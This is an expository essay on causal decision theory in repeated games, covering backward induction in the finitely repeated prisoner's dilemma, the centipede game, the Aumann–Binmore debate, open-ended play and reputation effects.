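# Causal decision theory in repeated games: the iterated prisoner's dilemma, blackmail and policy-level alternatives

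## How causal decision theory chooses, and what a repeated game is

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational person should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the person's ratings of how good each possible outcome would be, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about prediction. Its main rival is evidential decision theory, on which a person should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn they had chosen.

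The two theories agree on most everyday choices. CDT runs into difficulty when other people respond to the kind of agent they are dealing with. A CDT agent, meaning one that always follows the theory, seems bound to defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, although both players would do better by cooperating. It also seems bound to pay blackmailers who would never have threatened someone who refuses. Philosophers disagree about whether these outcomes reveal a fault in the theory, partly because they disagree about how to measure an agent's success. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat CDT's poor results in such cases as grounds for replacing it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks CDT gives the right answer in every version of the prediction puzzle, but concedes that 57 years of debate have produced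 no consensus.

### The rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, so she decides not to study. Her mistake is to treat the probability of passing as the same whether or not she studies, when studying raises it. Any workable theory has to let the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act, but causal and evidential decision theory differ in which kind of dependence they count. An act can make a good outcome more likely, or it can merely be a sign that the outcome was already likely, and causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the first kind.

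MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity that a CDT agent maximises in this way (with the notation slightly simplified):

E[ U | do(D = d), O = o ]

U is utility, D is the decision, d is an available act, and O = o is what the agent has observed so far. The agent computes this expectation for each act and picks the act with the highest one. Without the "do", the formula would condition on D = d as ordinary evidence and would be the evidential rule.

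The "do" stands for an intervention, an idea from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the steps in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The agent represents the situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects, where one node is the agent's act. To evaluate an act d, the agent cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to d, and recomputes the probabilities of everything downstream. Everything else keeps the probability it had before.

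So the agent holds fixed the past, its own character, and any opinion that somebody has already formed about it. "Fixed" does not mean "known". The agent may be very unsure what somebody thinks of it, but it must carry the same uncertainty into its assessment of every act. A controlled trial gives a fair picture of what this involves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could in principle estimate the probabilities CDT needs by finding similar agents in the same situation, assigning each of them an act at random, and recording how they fare. Random assignment breaks the link between what an agent does and what sort of agent it is. (It has to come from outside, so that nobody who was predicting the agents could have seen it coming.)

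Other formulations reach the same place without graphs. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, have the agent ask of each act what would happen if he performed it, and weigh outcomes by the probabilities of those "if I were to" statements. David Lewis's version, from 1981, starts from what he called dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what he does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the expected utility of an act A is

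EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K and A)

and the important feature is that P(K) stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. James Joyce, in a 1999 book, gave a general theorem from which either theory follows, depending on how one reads the probabilities in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the various versions of CDT agree in their recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

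### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about two prisoners. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table below shows the standard payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
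|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the ranking of the outcomes matters for the dilemma itself. From best to worst, a player's outcomes are defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. These particular numbers are also convenient because defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and the other player's cooperation always adds 2 to it.

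Suppose the other player will cooperate with some fixed probability p. Cooperating then yields 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which comes to 2p. Defecting yields 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise:

3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever p is. A player therefore needs to know only his own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, and needs no opinion about the other player. Two CDT agents both defect and get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 2 each.

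Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the game played by two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. Both will make the same choice, so neither can get 3 or 0. But neither choice causes the other, so intervening on one agent's act doesn't change the other's. This means p stays fixed, and 2p + 1 is still more than 2p. Both CDT agents therefore defect, and each gets 1.

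An evidential decision theorist calculates expected value using the probability q that the two players choose alike. Cooperating is then worth 2q, and defecting is worth 1q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above three quarters. The other player therefore only has to be a fairly good likeness, not a perfect copy. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, accepts this as a description of what the evidence shows but still defends defection, no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are of deciding alike. He argues that the other player will defect or not regardless of what one does, and that one is better off defecting in either case.

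Lewis's title refers to a puzzle about prediction that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. CDT agents take both boxes because the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box because people who do so nearly always find the million. Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two of these problems side by side, with each player's choice serving as the "prediction" of the other's.

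### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game repeatedly, and in each round (one play of the game) they know what happened in all the earlier rounds. A player can then punish defection by defecting later, or reward cooperation by cooperating later. The formula for CDT stays the same, but the causal graph changes because the present act may now affect the other player's future moves.

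A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In a two-round game against such a player, someone who defects twice gets 3 and then 1, for a total of 4. Someone who cooperates and then defects gets 2 and then 3, for a total of 5, which is more than any other sequence earns. A CDT agent who knew it was facing tit for tat would therefore cooperate in the first round, because doing so causes the other player to cooperate in the second.

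In general, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the present round. If it raises the probability that the other player cooperates in the next round by x, it raises the agent's expected payoff there by 2x. So even an agent that looks only one round ahead does better by cooperating whenever x is more than one half. This is the same threshold that the evidential decision theorist used against a near-copy. When two players choose alike three quarters of the time, the other player cooperates with probability three quarters if one cooperates and one quarter if one defects, a difference of exactly one half. The evidential theorist will act on a link of that strength wherever it comes from, while the CDT agent will act on it only if the act causes the response.

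In a single game the CDT agent could ignore p, but in a repeated game it needs beliefs about how the other player will respond, and its choice depends heavily on them. The other player may be able to respond but not do so, as in David Hume's example of two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain if they helped each other with the harvest, but the one whose corn ripens second expects no help once his neighbour's crop is in, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests. A known last round creates a similar difficulty, and backward induction (solving a game from its last move back to its first) extends it to all the earlier rounds.

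### Three ways of responding to what an agent is like

Tit for tat responds to a record of past acts. People can also adapt their behaviour to an agent's in at least two other ways, and much of the argument about CDT in repeated games depends on distinguishing the three.

A predictor forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. She needs no supernatural powers, and might rely on an interview, knowledge of the agent's character or, if the agent is a computer program, its code. The philosopher David Gauthier called a player whose intentions are fully visible to others "transparent", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people, who often predict one another successfully, are at least translucent. The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate either. By Neal's calculation, the two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem even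 if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time (0.5005).

Two players' choices can be linked because they reason in the same way, even if neither predicts the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that the other will display the same answer for that sum, though neither influences the other. This report uses the term "logical dependence" for this kind of link, in which two outputs are correlated because they come from the same computation, without either causing the other. Lewis would have seen little difference between this and prediction, since he thought the best way to predict somebody was to build a replica and watch what it does.

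A CDT agent considers how its act will affect the record, but leaves out a forecast already made and a copy's simultaneous choice. The present act cannot affect either of these, so the intervention holds them fixed.

The division depends on which acts come before which forecasts, not on whether a predictor is present. Suppose somebody forecasts an agent's choice in every round and bases each forecast on the agent's earlier choices. Today's choice then causally affects tomorrow's forecast, and a CDT agent will take that into account while still ignoring the link between today's choice and today's forecast. Neal deliberately rules this out in his statement of Newcomb's problem by giving participants no motive to influence later predictions, which he thinks probably requires each of them to play only once. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses results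 about repeated games to argue that one should take both boxes if the problem comes up once, and only the opaque box if it recurs indefinitely.

### Acts, policies and precommitments

An act is what an agent does at one point of choice, such as defecting in round three. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible observation or history; game theorists call it a strategy. "Always defect" and tit for tat are both policies, but most policies are much more complicated. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma, a policy must specify a first move and then a second move for each of the four ways the first round could go, which makes five choices and 32 possible policies. With three rounds, there are 21 choices and more than two million policies.

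CDT in its usual form evaluates individual acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the common justification that an agent directly controls only the options it can adopt immediately and at will, so it cannot carry out next year's choices now. On this view, a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational, with no separate test for the whole sequence.

An agent can sometimes fix a later choice in advance by making a precommitment, such as signing an enforceable contract. A precommitment is an act with effects, so CDT agents can value it like any other act. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would eagerly bind itself to taking one box if it got the offer before the predictor made her forecast. The same offer would have no value to the agent after the forecast.

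In the exact-copy case, CDT's recommendation depends on when the choice is made. Soares and Fallenstein consider a programmer who can rewrite one of the two agents after the copying but before the game. According to CDT, she should make it defect, because her change doesn't affect what the other agent does. If she instead writes the program before the copying, her choice causes the behaviour of both players. She is then choosing between payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, so according to CDT she should write a program that cooperates.

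## Why a known last round leads to defection in every round

In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, each player is in the position of Hume's farmer whose own crop is already in, because cooperating can no longer earn any cooperation in return. Suppose that two CDT agents, Ann and Bob, will play exactly 100 rounds at the standard payoffs. Each ends with 200 if both cooperate throughout, but only 100 if both defect throughout. Backward induction implies that both will defect in every round and end with 100 each.

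### The argument, round by round

Round 100 is the last, so Ann's move can't influence any later move by Bob, and she faces an ordinary single prisoner's dilemma. Defecting raises her payoff by exactly 1 whatever Bob does and whatever happened in the first 99 rounds. Bob is in the same position, so both defect.

In round 99, Ann can see that Bob will defect in round 100 whatever she does now. Cooperating would lower her payoff for the round by 1, and she could make up the loss only if cooperating made Bob more likely to cooperate later, which it can't. So she defects in round 99, and Bob does too.

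For the general step, suppose that both players will defect in every round after round k, whatever has happened by then. Ann's total from round k onwards is

(her payoff in round k) + (100 − k) × 1

and the second term is the same whichever act she chooses. Defecting adds 1 to the first term, so she defects in round k after any history. That supplies the assumption for round k − 1, and repeating the step brings the argument back to round 1.

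This conclusion covers every position the players could conceivably be in, including round 60 after 59 rounds of cooperation. A pair of policies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other from every such position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the proof that constant defection is the only one here. A Nash equilibrium requires only that each policy be a best reply to the other as the game actually goes, and many pairs of policies meet that requirement. For example, Bob might plan to cooperate only after he has cooperated twice, which makes no difference because he never cooperates.

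Even so, nobody actually cooperates in any of these equilibria. Suppose somebody did, and Ann cooperated in the last round where anyone did. Both players defected after that, so she got 1 in each later round. If she had defected in that round, she would have earned 1 more in it, and by continuing to defect she could have guaranteed herself at least 1 in every later round. Her policy was therefore not a best reply.

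The argument goes back at least to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). *Backward induction in games* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes backward induction as the standard way to solve finite games in which players move in turn, despite its counterintuitive results in several well-known cases. Real players don't follow it. In long games of known length, people behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds.

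Yudkowsky gave the puzzle higher stakes in 2008. In his version, humanity plays 100 rounds against a machine that values only paperclips, with humanity's payoffs in millions of lives and the machine's in paperclips. Neither player cares about the other's goal, so sympathy can't explain why cooperation seems attractive. Under the standard payoffs, mutual defection in every round saves 100 million people, and mutual cooperation saves 200 million. Yudkowsky thought it inconsistent to accept defection in a single game while looking for excuses to reject it over 100 rounds. (His own case for cooperating rests on a separate argument, that the players reason similarly.) But the argument for defection is stronger in a single game, because there it holds whatever Ann believes about Bob. In the repeated game, it depends on many beliefs about him.

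### What the argument assumes

The players must know the length of the game, and each must know that the other knows it. If Ann thinks there might be a round 101, her reasoning about round 100 fails, and the induction cannot start.

The players must also follow CDT, choosing each round's act by its effects instead of selecting a policy for all 100 rounds and sticking to it.

The remaining premise is about what the players believe about each other. In round 100 Ann needs no beliefs about Bob. In round 99 she has to believe that Bob will choose rationally, meaning as CDT prescribes, in round 100. In round 98 she has to believe that Bob will be rational in round 99 and that he will then believe that she will be rational in round 100. Each earlier round adds another layer, so by round 1 the beliefs are nested 99 deep.

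The argument also requires the players to keep these beliefs whatever happens. Even after many rounds in which neither has defected, each must be sure that the other will defect in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point and credits it to Rabinowicz and others.

CDT takes an agent's beliefs as given and selects an act, so it does not require anyone to hold such beliefs. A CDT agent who is certain that she is facing tit for tat will cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, because this earns her 201 and constant defection would earn her only 102. A CDT agent must defect in round 100, but in every earlier round her choice depends on how she thinks the other player would respond if she cooperated.

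### A surprising move as evidence

In *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989), Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden attacked the premise about beliefs. They argued that the players are not entitled to assume that they will still believe in each other's rationality later in the game. If the backward induction argument is sound, a rational player defects in round 1. So if Ann cooperates then, Bob has evidence that she is not rational in the required sense, or that she doesn't believe that he is. He may start to think that she will reward cooperation, and Ann may cooperate to give him that impression.

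Three rounds are enough to show how this could work. Two are too few, because Bob will defect in round 2 whatever he makes of Ann's first move. Suppose that Bob defects in round 1, as he should according to the argument, and that Ann surprises him by cooperating. He now wonders whether she is playing something like tit for tat. If he thinks that cooperating in round 2 would raise the probability of her cooperating in round 3 by more than one half, he should cooperate according to CDT. Ann, who has foreseen this, defects in round 2, and both defect in round 3. She gets 0, 3 and 1, a total of 4, whereas constant defection would have given her 3. Bob gets 3, 0 and 1, also a total of 4.

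Ann doesn't have to be sure of Bob's reaction. If she thinks he will cooperate in round 2 with probability y after her surprising move, and will otherwise defect, she expects

0 + (3y + 1(1 − y)) + 1 = 2 + 2y

from cooperating first and defecting afterwards. This is more than 3 whenever y is above one half. She is following CDT throughout, since her first move pays only through its effect on what Bob believes and does.

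But if cooperating in round 1 is Ann's best move, then it was rational, and Bob should not have taken it as a sign of irrationality. If he still believes she is rational, he will defect in round 2, and her cooperation will have been a mistake. Game theorists call this the backward induction paradox. Some conclude that the usual assumptions about rationality are self-defeating, since they seem to imply both that Ann should defect in every round and that she would do better if she didn't. Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* describes a related problem: assuming common knowledge of rationality can make the theory of a game inconsistent at some point in the game. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.) Bicchieri argued that game theorists don't need such a strong assumption.

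In *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), Howard Sobel replied that the critics had misread the premises. He argued that they take the premises in the indicative, as claims about what the players in fact do and believe. On that reading, "the players are rational" implies nothing about round 60 after 59 rounds of cooperation, because rational players would never get there. Sobel instead put the premises in the subjunctive, so that ideally rational players would still be rational, and would still take each other to be rational, even if they had been cooperating up to now. With these premises, the argument for constant defection works again.

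Sobel's repair is logically valid, but it requires Bob to treat Ann's 59 acts of cooperation as slips that give no evidence about what she will do in round 60. That would be reasonable if he knew that her hand sometimes hit the wrong button at random. It is hard to see why he should think so when the slips are regular and work to her advantage. Sobel stressed that the argument implies little about ordinary, imperfect players.

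In the later paper *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter identify more exactly what the players have to know. They consider games in which players move one at a time, and treat each decision as if it belonged to a separate agent. Each player must know that the players are rational at later decisions, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob can therefore decide that Ann's first move was irrational without contradicting himself, provided he is still certain that her later moves will be rational. The result doesn't give him a reason for that certainty.

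John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a weaker premise in 1999. They accepted that a surprising move might destroy the common belief in rationality, and that past irrationality might affect present play. They assumed only that the players share the belief at the beginning and keep it as long as nobody makes an irrational move. They argued that this is enough to restore the standard conclusion in the centipede, a simpler game with the same structure of temptation. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* weakens the premise differently for the prisoner's dilemma. The players need not believe that they will be rational later, as long as they don't believe that they will be irrational. The paper concludes only that two initially rational agents would *decide* always to defect. Neither version requires Bob to remain confident in Ann's rationality after a surprising move. But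 when Ann considers cooperating, she still has to estimate how Bob would respond, and the weaker premises give her less basis for that estimate than the original did.

### What Aumann proved, and what Binmore denies

Much of the later debate concerns the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns, and whoever has the move can stop the game or let it continue. Continuing increases the total payoff, but a player who continues gets less than they would have by stopping if the other player then stops. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) uses a three-move version in which Ann moves first and last and Bob moves second.

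| How the game goes | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 3 |
| Both continue, then Ann stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue, then Ann continues again | 3 | 5 |

At the last move Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she stops. Bob expects this and prefers 3 to 2, so he stops at his move. Ann expects that and prefers 2 to 1, so she stops at once. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 0, although both would have received more if Ann and then Bob had continued, whatever Ann did at the last move.

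Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that in a game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and know every earlier move, play follows the backward-induction path if the players' rationality is common knowledge. The proof is not in doubt, and Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, carried it out in Coq, a computer proof checker. Critics instead questioned Aumann's premise that players would act rationally at every decision point, including points they know the game will never reach. They objected that if a player did leave the backward-induction path, rationality would no longer be common knowledge, and the reasoning that told her to stay on it would have lost its basis.

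In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) thought this objection unsound, but showed that he could avoid the issue for the centipede. He assumed only that, at the start, the players have common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the points the game actually reaches. If the last point the game could reach under this assumption were Ann's second move, Bob would have known when he let the game continue that she was about to stop and leave him with 2, when he could have had 3, so his choice was not rational. If the last point were Bob's move, Ann would have known that he was about to stop and leave her with 1, when she could have had 2, so her choice was not rational either. The game therefore cannot get past Ann's first move.

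Aumann's theorem doesn't cover the 100-round prisoner's dilemma as stated, because it applies to games of perfect information and here the players move simultaneously in each round. (It does cover a version in which they take turns, like Hume's farmers.) Simultaneous moves usually matter because each player has to guess what the other is doing, and common knowledge of rationality may not be enough to work that out. In the prisoner's dilemma the guess doesn't affect the choice, because defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does, so the reasoning of Aumann's second proof still applies. Suppose that round t is the last in which either player could cooperate. A player who cooperated in it would know that both would defect in every later round, and so would know that defecting from round t onwards would bring at least 1 more. Cooperating would therefore be irrational, so no such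 round exists. The reasoning does not extend to repeated games in which a single round has several stable outcomes, because players can then reward or punish each other by choosing among those outcomes, even near the end.

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Ken Binmore accepts that such conclusions follow from their premises but thinks the premises leave out what matters. He argues that a rational player stays on the expected path because of what she estimates would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be irrational, so the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of her irrationality when deciding how to respond. Aumann insisted that his theorem does not cover what players would do off the path. Binmore replies that, in that case, it cannot explain why staying on the path is rational.

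Suppose Bob would continue with probability r. With the payoffs in the table, Ann expects 1(1 − r) + 4r = 1 + 3r from continuing and 2 from stopping. Stopping is her best choice only if r is one third or less, but r does not appear in the proof that she stops. Binmore points to a Nash equilibrium in which Ann is certain to stop and Bob would continue with probability one third if he had the move. Ann is then indifferent, so continuing would be as rational for her as stopping.

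Binmore's complaint has particular force under CDT, because a CDT agent compares the effects of all the acts open to her, including the ones she won't choose. If Ann knows that both players will in fact behave rationally, she knows how the game will go. But to decide whether to continue, she also needs to know what would happen if she did, and Aumann deliberately leaves this open in his second proof.

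The disagreement is largely about how to read that "if". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved, apparently against Aumann, that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. In *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, Halpern (2016) built a model in which both results are true, and traced the difference to how each man interprets what a player would do if the game reached a certain point. Roughly, Aumann keeps the players' expectations about later moves fixed when he supposes the game has reached an unexpected point, while Stalnaker lets them revise those expectations. Binmore later moved some way towards Aumann's position, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

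### Why it matters that the same player moves again

Asheim and Brunnschweiler work out when the critics' objection applies. In their centipede, Bob gets 3 by stopping. If he thinks Ann will continue at her last move with probability q, he expects 2(1 − q) + 5q, or 2 + 3q, from continuing, so he should continue if q is at least one third. Ann, as before, should continue at her first move if she thinks the probability that Bob will continue is at least one third. Neither needs to think the other is likely to depart from backward induction.

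Bob could come to such a belief even if he starts out certain that Ann is rational. Asheim and Brunnschweiler represent a player's beliefs as a main hypothesis and fallbacks that the player adopts only if events refute the main one. Bob's main hypothesis might be that Ann will stop at once. If she continues, he turns to a fallback, which might make her equally likely to stop or continue at her last move. One half is more than one third, so he continues. With beliefs of this kind, common belief in rationality rules out only Ann's plan to continue twice. The game can still end at Ann's first move, at Bob's move, or at Ann's last move, where she stops with 4.

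If a third player, Carol, makes the last move instead and receives the same payoffs as Ann, backward induction works as before, but Bob can no longer learn anything about the last player from Ann's first move. Carol will stop, because 4 is more than 3. Bob expects this even if Ann surprises him by continuing, so he would stop, and Ann therefore stops at once. Asheim and Brunnschweiler prove this for all games of perfect information in which each player moves only once and no player is indifferent between the outcomes of different choices. In these games, only the backward-induction choices survive if everyone believes that the players are rational, rules out no possible move completely, and treats different players' choices as independent. If a player moves more than once, other outcomes can survive too.

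This result requires Bob to treat Ann's and Carol's behavior as independent. If he thinks they may share some quirk, Ann's surprising move is again evidence about Carol, and he may continue. Asheim and Brunnschweiler knew of no experiment comparing the two versions of the game. They cite experiments by Martin Dufwenberg and Matt Van Essen in which backward induction sometimes failed even though each player moved only once, and they think this may show that real players lack the common belief in rationality.

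The objection can apply at many points in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, because each player moves 100 times. It would no longer apply if Ann and Bob each sent a new delegate to every round, chosen independently of the others and concerned with the principal's total. If Ann's delegate cooperated in round 1, Bob's delegate in round 2 would learn nothing from that about Ann's later delegates. Reinhard Selten's 1975 theory of equilibrium similarly treats a person's successive decisions as if a separate agent made each one.

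It also matters what "Bob believes Ann is rational" means. For Asheim and Brunnschweiler, Bob's main hypothesis must contain only rational play, but his fallbacks may contain anything. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, uses a stricter definition, on which Bob must regard every irrational possibility as infinitely less likely than any rational one. After a surprise, he still prefers an explanation on which Ann is rational, if he can find one. Under this definition, common belief in rationality does make the first player stop at once in every centipede game. The two results differ mainly because only the second requires players to keep believing in each other's rationality after a surprise, where possible.

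Brandenburger also shows that a mistake about what the other player believes can be enough to make a player continue, even when both players are rational and each believes that the other is. One of his examples has the payoffs of the table with 1 added to each of Bob's. Ann thinks Bob believes there is an even chance that she will continue at her last move, which would be irrational. If he did believe this, he would expect 4.5 from continuing and 4 from stopping. So Ann continues, expecting Bob to do the same and planning to stop at her next move and collect 4. But Bob expects her to stop then, so he stops first and she gets 1.

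### How much of the loss is due to CDT

Backward induction shows that two CDT agents will defect in all 100 rounds if each is certain that the other is a CDT agent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, and if all of this certainty would survive any history of play. If their common knowledge covers only the rounds they actually play, the version of Aumann's proof given above still implies that they will defect throughout. But that proof doesn't establish how the other agent would react to cooperation, so it is incomplete as advice to a CDT agent deciding whether to cooperate.

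CDT by itself accounts for only 1 point of the gap between 100 and 200, and the other 99 depend on what the players believe about each other. Suppose that Ann and Bob are both CDT agents, but that each thinks the other may well be playing tit for tat. They might cooperate for 99 rounds and defect only in the last, where CDT requires defection whatever they believe. Each would then end with 199.

A critic of CDT can still object that two CDT agents can lose almost half their winnings by learning that they are both CDT agents. Ann and Bob reached 199 while each wrongly suspected the other of being a tit-for-tat player. If somebody had told them the truth about each other at the start, so convincingly that no later move could make them doubt it, they would have ended with 100.

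## How an open end or a doubt about the other player restores cooperation

The argument for defecting in every round assumes that both players can foresee the last round and that each is sure how the other would respond to cooperation. If there is no foreseeable last round, or if there is a small doubt about how a player would respond, a CDT agent can have a purely self-interested reason to cooperate.

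### When there may always be another round

Suppose that after every round there is a fixed probability δ that Ann and Bob will play another. The average length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or ten rounds if δ is 0.9. Bob's policy is grim trigger, which means that he cooperates until Ann defects once and then defects for ever. Ann knows this. Her expected totals are

always cooperate: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

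always defect: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

and cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. Defecting gains her 1 now and costs her 1 in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 she can expect exactly one later round. She has no reason to switch to defection later on, because her prospects look the same in every round she reaches.

A game with δ = 1/2 lasts only two rounds on average, so an open-ended game with a longer average length can give a CDT agent reason to cooperate. By contrast, two fully informed CDT agents would defect throughout a game of exactly 100 rounds. With an open end, Ann never reaches a round in which she knows that Bob will have no chance to respond.

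If both players use grim trigger and δ is at least one half, each policy is a best reply to the other, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Many less severe policies also support such an equilibrium. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Anyone who meets a partner does best for herself by cooperating fully, so a CDT agent needs no goodwill to cooperate.

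But constant defection is still an equilibrium too, however high δ is. If Bob will defect whatever Ann does, each act of cooperation costs her 1 and brings nothing back. CDT doesn't choose between the two equilibria, and Ann has to fall back on her beliefs about Bob. Suppose she thinks he plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Opening with cooperation costs her 1 if he is a defector and gains her δ/(1 − δ) − 1 if he isn't, so she should cooperate when

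q > (1 − δ)/δ

To cooperate at δ = 1/2, she would have to be certain that he is a grim-trigger player. At δ = 2/3 she would have to think this more likely than not, and at δ = 0.99 a probability just over 1% is enough.

### A limit that nobody expects to reach

No human relationship can go on for ever, and in the 1980s the philosopher Gregory Kavka used this fact to extend the backward induction argument. He was speaking for the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no advantage in cooperation. Kavka argued that the players needn't know which round will be the last, as long as they know a maximum number of rounds. If the maximum is 1,000, Ann and Bob would both defect in round 1,000 if they ever reached it, and backward induction would then lead them to defect in every earlier round, even if the game will probably stop long before the limit.

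Magnus Jiborn and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2003 that the assumption of a known limit stops being plausible once it is made precise enough for the argument. Two neighbours can be quite sure that they won't exchange favours a million times. But the induction works only if there is a particular round that they would be certain was the last if they reached it. Neighbours who had exchanged 999,999 favours would have good reason to doubt whatever had made them think a million was impossible.

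Jiborn and Rabinowicz rebuilt the Foole's argument on weaker and more plausible assumptions rather than concluding that he was wrong. The standard payoffs show how an assumption weaker than a known limit on the number of rounds could be enough. Suppose the players agree that, from some round on, the probability of another round will always be below one third. Ann can get at most 3 in a later round and can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so cooperating now can gain her at most 2 in each later round. She expects fewer than 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 such rounds. Her expected gain is therefore less than the 1 she loses by cooperating now, so she should defect whatever she believes about Bob. Both players will defect from that point on, and backward induction can start there, given the usual beliefs. The cooperative result for an open-ended game thus depends on the chance of another round staying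 high however long the players have already played. That may be a fair assumption about two firms, but it is less fair about two very old people.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to support cooperation, even in a game that is sure to end. In other repeated games too, such a departure allows an equilibrium to come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure on his own.

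### A small chance of meeting tit for tat

Now suppose the number of rounds, n, is common knowledge again, but Ann is unsure of Bob's strategy. She assigns probability p to his playing tit for tat and 1 − p to his always defecting. The table compares two policies she might follow.

| Ann's policy | Total if Bob plays tit for tat | Total if Bob always defects | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | n + 2 | n | n + 2p |
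| Tit for tat, but defect in the last round | 2n + 1 | n − 1 | n − 1 + p(n + 2) |

The second expected total exceeds the first by pn − 1, so the cooperative policy is better when p is greater than 1/n. Over 100 rounds, p must exceed 1%. Ann risks losing 1 point in the first round for the chance of gaining 99. If she thinks there is a 10% probability that Bob plays tit for tat, she expects 109.2 points from the cooperative policy and 100.2 from constant defection.

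This calculation leaves out another policy. Bob's first move shows which kind of player he is, whatever Ann does in that round. She could therefore defect in round 1 and keep defecting if he defected too, but if he cooperated, make amends by cooperating in round 2 while he punishes her. Against tit for tat this earns 3 in round 1, 0 in round 2, 2 in each later round before the last, and 3 in the last, a total of 2n. Against a constant defector it earns n, so the expected total is n + pn. In any game of three or more rounds this beats constant defection however small p is, and it beats opening with cooperation when p is below one half. Ann can't make amends to a grim-trigger player, though. If that is the cooperative kind of player she has in mind, the totals in the table stay the same and the threshold for opening with cooperation is exactly 1/n.

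### When the other player has a reputation to keep

So far Bob's behaviour has been fixed in advance. But if he isn't a tit-for-tat player, he is more likely to be a CDT agent with plans of his own than someone who always defects. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) analysed this case in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their main model, Ann is rational and assigns a small probability p to Bob being able to play only tit for tat. Otherwise he is rational too. They looked for sequential equilibria, in which each player's move at every point is the best one given how play will continue and the player's beliefs, updated as far as possible on what has happened so far.

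Suppose Ann has just cooperated and Bob is a CDT agent. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate in the next round, so if Bob defects, it becomes common knowledge that he is rational. The backward induction argument then applies, and he gets 1 a round. If he cooperates, Ann still can't rule out that he is a tit-for-tat player, and further cooperation remains possible. He therefore imitates tit for tat with certainty as long as enough rounds remain. Ann can work this out, so she has a reason to cooperate even if she is almost sure that he is only pretending.

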